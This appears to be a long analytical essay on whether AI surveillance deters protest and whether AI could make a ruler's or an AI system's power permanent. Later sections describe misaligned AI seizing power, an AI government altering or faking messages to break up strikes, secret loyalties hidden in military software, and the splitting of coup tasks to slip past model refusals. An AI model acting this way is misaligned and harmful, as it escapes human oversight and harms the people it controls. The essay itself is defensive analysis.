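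Who leaves matters more than how many do. In Kazakhstan, people who followed foreign media reacted most, and organisers may well have similar habits. Suppose that 60 of the messenger's users are dockers who follow foreign news, including the six organisers. If half of the other 54 stop using it, the organisers' share of this group rises from 10% to 18%. The anonymity set that matters to a detective could therefore shrink even as the city-wide one grows.

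There is less evidence on whether surveillance leads people to adopt privacy tools. Karpa cites research by Hobbs and Roberts, who found that people responded to blocked websites by using circumvention tools. Blocking may spread these tools more than fear of surveillance does, because people want to regain access to the websites.

Masks have also become more common at some protests, though a docker who wore one to a secret meeting would still be conspicuous. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests* describes students on university campuses covering their faces with masks and keffiyehs because of cameras. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, suggests that such "self-shielded" protest could become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations, or that surveillance could give governments a lasting advantage.

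### The panopticon bluff

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time, so inmates would have to behave as if he were always watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI gives governments a similar advantage, because people who believe it can detect everything will obey even where nobody is monitoring them. They expect that once people see the technology make mistakes, this "panopticon bluff" will fail and their fear will turn into anger.

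Xu's students and Karpa's respondents changed their answers after reading a few sentences, although nobody had increased the actual surveillance. Belief in surveillance can therefore deter people by itself, at least in a survey. Governments also encourage this belief. A Zimbabwean security minister warned that "no one can hide from us in this country", and Stevens and colleagues describe officials trying to intimidate activists by showing them their own posts. In 2019 Kazakhstan required people to install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic. It was active for only about three weeks, but Karpa argues that it showed the population what the government could do.

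There is much less evidence that people usually overestimate surveillance. Some of the Zimbabweans' suspicions were correct, as the woman with the undercover partner found. Snowden's disclosures had an effect because the NSA was collecting more than many people had realised. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* notes that many people do not know how widely governments use facial recognition.

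Data from China suggest that people respond to cameras they can see. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. The most heavily monitored places had fewer protests, but only within 200 metres of the cameras, and some protests may have moved slightly further away. The effect should have reached further if cameras had convinced people that the state saw everything.

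Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially where cameras were dense. The paper attributes this to police stopping organisers before protests grow. A citywide reputation for identifying protesters could produce the same pattern, even if the police were bluffing.

It is also uncertain whether exposing a bluff would make people less afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people rely less on software after seeing it make mistakes. But a docker can distrust a face-matching system and still fear that it will get him arrested by mistake. Murray and colleagues found that uncertainty about who was an informer made activists more suspicious. In Kazakhstan, promising people encryption did not make them more willing to answer, though they may not have believed the promise.

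### Automatic enforcement and social change

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (July 2026), Schneier expects AI systems to combine facial recognition, digital tracking and large databases so they can detect even minor offences, such as littering, and fine people immediately. He draws on a new book by Penney, who argues that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people more conformist, and that their effects add up.

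Schneier's main concern is social change that begins with people breaking rules. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral, and many people came to accept them before the law changed. That acceptance required a counterculture in which people could live differently and show others that it did no harm. Schneier concludes that social progress becomes impossible to the extent that surveillance stops people from experimenting in this way.

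The studies support a weaker version of this argument. Stoycheff found that people with minority opinions were especially likely to hold back, and new movements consist of such people. But most of Penney's readers kept reading, and most of Karpa's respondents kept answering. Many Iranian women also kept going without headscarves despite cameras and automated warnings.

These women had the advantage of numbers. A movement with a few dozen members would find it much harder to survive daily fines for every member. None of the experiments tested immediate punishment of this kind, so they may greatly underestimate its effect. The argument is most convincing for new movements whose members must break the law where a machine can detect it. It applies less well to the dockers' early meetings, which look like ordinary visits to a friend.

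### Worries, intentions and people who had already quit

LVT's *Survey Shows Americans Have Safety Concerns About Civic Activities* reports that 63% of respondents to a Harris Poll worried that facial recognition could track them if they attended a protest or another civic event. The poll covered 2,089 American adults (TechBuzz News, 2026) and was commissioned by LVT, which sells security cameras. People who worry about being tracked may still go, perhaps wearing a mask, so the available surveys don't directly measure facial recognition's effect on protest. A direct test would tell some people that police planned to use it at a real demonstration and then count who came.

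Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes an experiment that came closer to measuring deterrence. Some participants read that a proposed government system could identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest. But the experiment measured participants' support for the system, not whether it would deter them from protesting.

Stated intentions may overstate or understate what people would actually do. Xu's students risked nothing by saying they would join an imaginary complaint, and some might have backed out of a real one. Others who said no might have joined after seeing their friends do so. Results from democracies are also hard to apply elsewhere, because an American who comments on airstrikes has much less to fear than a Ugandan opposition activist. Surveys under a dictatorship may not fill this gap, since people may hide their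 fear from researchers too.

The interviews in Zimbabwe and Uganda probably understate withdrawal, because most of the interviewees were still politically active. Several other Zimbabweans declined to take part or did not reply, and Stevens and colleagues remarked that surveillance had to some extent chilled their own research. People who had left politics years earlier were even less likely to be on a list of potential interviewees. Researchers could look for them in old membership records and ask why they left, but keeping a list of former members would be dangerous in a country with an active secret police.

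## Arguments that AI could make a ruling power permanent

A government can suppress protest for years without becoming permanent. The dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues studied had an average collapse risk of 3.7% a year. If that risk stays constant, a dictatorship has an even chance of lasting another 18 years. Protests brought down 23% of those that fell, so eliminating that threat and changing nothing else would raise the 18 years to about 24. Eliminating coups as well would raise it to 27. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require an annual risk of about 0.07%, roughly a fiftieth of the average.

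These sums treat the dangers to a ruler as separate, but they are connected. Officers who fear surveillance may plot less, and an opposition that cannot organise is unlikely to win an election. Even so, anyone who argues that AI could entrench a ruler has to explain how it would block almost every way of losing power, including some that don't involve organisers like the six dockworkers.

### Why Stalin's and Mao's systems changed

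The economist Bryan Caplan examined those other ways in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter concerns governments that try to remake human nature and therefore control nearly every part of people's lives. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while millions were starving, and that reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

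In his account, the Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve the old system. Senior officials had lost faith in it, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A ruler could prevent such comparisons by closing the borders, but a closed country learns slowly and eventually falls behind neighbours that could conquer it.

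Caplan thinks better surveillance would help a totalitarian government find dissenters but would probably not prolong its rule. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to its rule was an official who doubted the system, kept quiet and rose to the top.

Caplan therefore worried most about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose doubters, genetic screening for docility, and treatments that keep a leader alive indefinitely. He also feared a world government, because it would have no freer neighbours. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If those were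 the only two possibilities, his figures would imply a roughly 20% chance of a single world state. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork, but his estimate depends heavily on whether rival states disappear.

### Storing a ruler's goals

AI might solve the succession problem without brain scans. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in a persistent AI system. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) had already explained how this might happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

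Finnveden and colleagues start from the durability of digital information. An institution can keep many copies of its goals and repair a damaged copy from the others. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all ten would fail in the same year about once every hundred billion billion years. The institution could also store whole AI systems, compare its running systems with the originals, and replace any that had drifted. If it had no military or economic rival, nobody outside could stop it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

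Holden Karnofsky made a similar claim about AI and lasting societies, but later listed it among the weakest points of his argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and mentions that he had linked to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing reasoning, but it describes what would be technically feasible under certain conditions without predicting that anyone will meet them.

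Preserving an instruction is also easier than applying it in new circumstances. A system could keep the order "suppress illegal strikes in the port" for a thousand years and still have to decide what it meant once the harbour had silted up. A stored copy of the original system could be consulted, but it would be judging conditions it had never encountered. The argument also depends on the builders being able to make a very capable system pursue exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

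Together, these arguments depend on six conditions. The ruler's agents must find organisers early, and somebody must act on what they find. Whoever enforces the ruler's orders must obey them. The ruler must know enough to avoid ruinous mistakes, foreign powers must not intervene, and each successor must keep the system going.

### Finding organisers and acting in time

Existing evidence only moderately supports the idea that surveillance can detect organised resistance early. Police do far better when they start with a known suspect than when they search a whole population. The Xinjiang authorities had an unusually large amount of data, yet most of the people they put in camps had no recorded part in any resistance.

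More capable AI could gather better evidence of organised resistance, although the statistical difficulty of detecting rare events would remain. No secret police force could recruit an informer in every circle of friends, but a language model could pose as a sympathetic docker in thousands of online groups, gain people's trust over several months, and ask who else was interested in a strike. This would reveal people's intentions, as informers do, on a scale so far possible only with phone records. None of the studies discussed here tested this method, so they may well understate what future governments could detect. It would still reveal little about six men who meet without their phones and recruit only people they have known for years, unless somebody also put microphones in their homes.

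A government that receives a warning may still fail to act on it effectively. Turkish intelligence had reportedly identified about 600 military personnel as suspected Gülen followers before the coup attempt of 2016, but did not prevent it. Automation helps most with penalties that can be imposed without sending officers, such as Henan's red health codes. A government could freeze the dockers' bank accounts or block their train tickets within seconds of the system flagging them. This could make organising harder, though the depositors in Henan still managed to protest.

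### Fewer people to persuade

AI might change the obedience of enforcers more than any other condition. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2025) argues that an automated police force needs fewer people, so a commander who wants to monopolise force has fewer people to win over. At the extreme, one person controlling the system could dominate an area "without any human allies or supporters".

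Tokson's main example is South Korea. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back. The soldiers did not fire. One opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. An automated system would not feel the shame she appealed to. Automating a surveillance office would also remove the staff who could become whistleblowers by copying and leaking its files.

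A shorter chain of command could make an order to fire on striking dockers much more likely to be carried out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order must pass through 50 people, any of whom could stop it, and that each has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is 36%. If software shortens the chain to five people, the chance that all of them obey is 90%. The real difference might be larger, because soldiers who see a comrade refuse may find the courage to do the same.

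But human enforcers have been an unreliable check on rulers. Bangladesh's army refused to fire on crowds in August 2024, but Iran's forces did so in January 2026. Automation would add little to the power of a ruler whose troops already shoot when ordered, and more to the power of one whose troops might refuse.

Much of Tokson's argument is also a projection. He cites early evidence that protest declines when police acquire AI surveillance, but that evidence comes from human police forces. The robots he describes patrol streets, follow wanted people until officers arrive, or fire nets at suspects. No government has yet tried to control a city with machines alone.

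A shorter chain also gives each remaining person more power. A regiment can replace a soldier who refuses orders, but a ruler who relies on five operators may be unable to replace one of them, and an operator could turn the machines on him. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could avoid depending on such people. It could build an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader instead of to the law. It could build a secret loyalty into software that an army then installs, so that the army's systems would obey somebody else during a coup. A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could also outdo everyone else at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper is about seizing power, but the same methods would help a ruler keep it.

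Rulers depend on workers as well as soldiers, which is why a dock strike matters to them. If machines unloaded the ships, the port would keep running even if all six dockers went on strike. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions. Opponents would then lose much of their leverage even without surveillance.

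### Flattery, foreign armies and heirs

AI would not necessarily free a ruler from the dictator's dilemma, in which fear stops people from telling him the truth. Caplan argues that officials in totalitarian states hesitate to mention a looming disaster because doing so sounds disloyal, and gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler planned to invade. Although an AI adviser has no career to protect, a ruler who dislikes its reports can order engineers to retrain it, and they will have a strong reason to make it agreeable.

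This matters more if the ruler has rivals. One bad decision can lose a war against a strong neighbour, but a world government could survive many mistakes. Caplan even thinks stagnation would make such a government more stable, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that weakens the regime".

Surveillance of citizens does little to keep out foreign armies. Iran's government crushed the January uprising, and by the end of February Israel and the United States were bombing the country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the rest. Caplan doubts that any country could keep such a monopoly for long enough, given modern communications. Clare also thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world, although AI might give one a decisive military and economic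 advantage. Most rulers would therefore remain vulnerable to foreign powers even if they met every other condition.

The last condition poses a dilemma for a ruler who wants an AI system to preserve his ideology after his death, because he must decide who may switch it off. If his heirs can, a reformer among them might do so, and he has not solved the problem of succession. If nobody can, the system rules instead of his heirs.

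### When AI systems hold power themselves

A ruler could give AI systems power, or the systems might take it while helping someone. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting a coup with AI would also make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to do the work and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time.

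The table compares rule by people who use AI with rule by AI systems. It leaves out foreign powers, which threaten a human ruler but would pose little threat to an AI system that ruled everywhere.

| Condition | People rule with AI | AI systems rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Officials distort data to meet quotas or hide trouble | No officials distort the data, but organisers are still rare |
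| Action on warnings | Staff may be too few, slow or corrupt | Machines can act at once, if there are enough of them |
| Obedient enforcers | Soldiers, operators and engineers can refuse | Only other AI systems can refuse |
| Sound information | Frightened people flatter the ruler | Copies of one model may all make the same mistake |
| Succession | Leaders die and heirs may reform | Systems do not age, but newer versions may have different goals |

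In most of the uprisings described earlier, people tried to influence somebody on the other side, such as an army commander or a party official with doubts. If AI systems held power and controlled the weapons, the dockers would have no soldiers to shame or generals to negotiate with.

Dockers planning a strike against a ruling AI system might have to organise over networks that the system runs. A human government that wants to read their messages usually has to break into an app, plant an informer or pressure a company. An AI system that operated the phones could read what people typed before it was encrypted. It could also delay a message, change the meeting time in it, or imitate the oldest docker's voice to call off the strike. It could remove the dockers' messaging app from every phone in the city, so that they could no longer hide among its ordinary users.

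Such a system could also watch people much more closely than the Stasi's informers did. With enough computing power, an AI government could assign a separate copy of a model to every resident. This would largely end the shortage of reviewers that now makes false alarms so hard to deal with. The copies would still have to infer people's intentions from incomplete evidence.

History offers very little evidence about how an AI government would treat organised resistance, because in all the cases from Guatemala to Iran the rulers were people who aged, quarrelled and needed other people to carry out their orders. Researchers can ask how the loss of some human enforcers would have changed those cases, but they have no comparable case of a government with no human members. The formal models don't help either, because they assume a ruler who wants to remain in office and for whom repression has drawbacks.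 It is also unclear whether an AI government would suppress a strike, since it might tolerate protest if it produced everything it needed without human labour.

### How such a government could still fall

A ruling power could not be permanent unless serious failures were extremely rare. If an automated state had a 1% chance each year of a breakdown serious enough for its opponents to overthrow it, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Automation could make such breakdowns rarer but also more complete, because machines that run the same software could all fail after one bad update, whereas police officers rarely all fail at once. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that an institution with no rivals could test each change for decades and keep independent backups. That is a reasonable answer for a world government, but a state in an arms race could not wait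 that long.

Opponents could make a ruler's AI systems fail. These systems need electricity, cooling, spare parts and chips, some of which arrive by sea, so dockers might do more damage by deliberately losing a few containers than by striking. Engineers could build in hidden access for themselves. The systems could also be secretly loyal to someone else, and a president who buys an automated police force cannot easily prove that it will obey him rather than its manufacturer.

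Rivals inside the government would have similar opportunities. Whoever administers an automated force would be in a much stronger position than the self-interested security agents in Dragu and Przeworski's model. A cautious ruler could divide control among several people, but he would again need to keep several people loyal.

Opponents can use AI too. It could help the dockers check whether a phone contains spyware, or generate a week of plausible movements for a phone left at home. In Dragu and Lupu's model, however, better technology on both sides eventually favours the government, if the government can stop any group with enough effort. A government can also require licences for powerful chips or cut off access to the best models. AI would therefore help resisters most where several companies or countries offer it and no single ruler can switch it off.

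AI systems might refuse to help a ruler entrench himself. Whether they do will depend largely on how developers train them and who can retrain them later.

These possibilities make it unlikely that surveillance alone could make a ruler's power permanent. A ruler who could find every organiser would still need reliable force, a safe succession and weak neighbours. Safeguards that stop a ruler from securing these may therefore matter as much as privacy rules. However, these possibilities do not prove that permanent rule is impossible, and a world government could guard against several of them at once.

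### Data limits and encryption

Limits on bulk data work at the earliest step, collection. If phone companies deleted location records after 30 days, police who first suspected the oldest docker in June could not look up who he had met in March. An aspiring autocrat who repealed the rule on taking office still could not recover the deleted records, so the dockers would have some time before the police built up a new archive.

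Tokson also proposes limits on use. American courts could let police search recorded video only after somebody reports a crime, and only for the places or people involved. Courts or legislatures could restrict such searches to serious crimes and bar AI systems from generating their own crime reports. These limits would still let police identify suspects after a robbery but would rule out most searches for people not suspected of a crime.

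Rules like these depend on the officials who apply them, so deleting data is more dependable than asking an officer to ignore it. Sania and colleagues compared systems including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and Xinjiang's police platform, and found that weak compliance by users could nullify human oversight. They call safeguards without real enforcement "symbolic". Dividing a system among many agencies and companies did not solve the problem, because it also made each of them harder to hold responsible. Features that enable authoritarian practices appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although the researchers had expected the two to differ greatly.

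Encryption that is switched on by default protects people without relying on officers to show restraint. It prevents a government from feeding everyone's messages to a language model as they cross the network, and using it arouses no suspicion. But it leaves metadata exposed, and it fails if a government or an AI system controls the phones themselves.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can forbid customers to use their models for mass surveillance. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026 tested such a ban. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any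 lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting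 down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In the latest assessment, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably rehear the case.

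Even if Anthropic won completely, the government could still find another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that Judge Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon drop Claude if it dislikes Anthropic's restrictions. The contractual ban also protected only Americans. A company can enforce a ban only on models it controls, not on ones that a government has built or downloaded.

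The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would leave the law as the only limit on how it uses AI, though the demand does not show that it planned mass surveillance. A ruler who wants to stay in power permanently will try to change the law. A ban by one company can delay such a ruler and make the demand public. Doing much more would require similar bans by every capable supplier, and the Pentagon's response gives other companies a reason not to impose them.

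### Models that refuse to help with a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems among several independent bodies. The rules are meant to replace the check that soldiers provide when they are unwilling to fire. If one model controls 1,000 drones, its refusal to fire on a crowd stops all of them, but anyone who finds a way round that refusal can make them all fire. Someone who persuades one soldier to shoot still has to convince the rest.

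Current safeguards are not strong enough to rely on in this way. ChatGPT helped with most of the direct surveillance requests in Hussain and Vincent's tests, and the Chinese operator in Anthropic's report got past Claude's initial refusal. A plotter could also split a coup into tasks that look innocent, such as writing a duty roster, mapping radio masts and drafting a decree. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the rule, so it protects best against customers and least against the developer's own leaders or a government that has taken over the company. Audits and shared access address that weakness better than the rule does.

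A model can block a coup only if it might refuse an order from the people in command, and the appeals court's majority was also very worried by a similar prospect in a military supplier. An army might accept a model that refused only in a few clearly defined cases, but attempts to seize power are seldom clearly defined at the time. President Yoon had been elected, and South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law. Parliament voted within hours to end his declaration, but the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office. A model that controlled the troops outside the National Assembly would have had to judge his orders that night.
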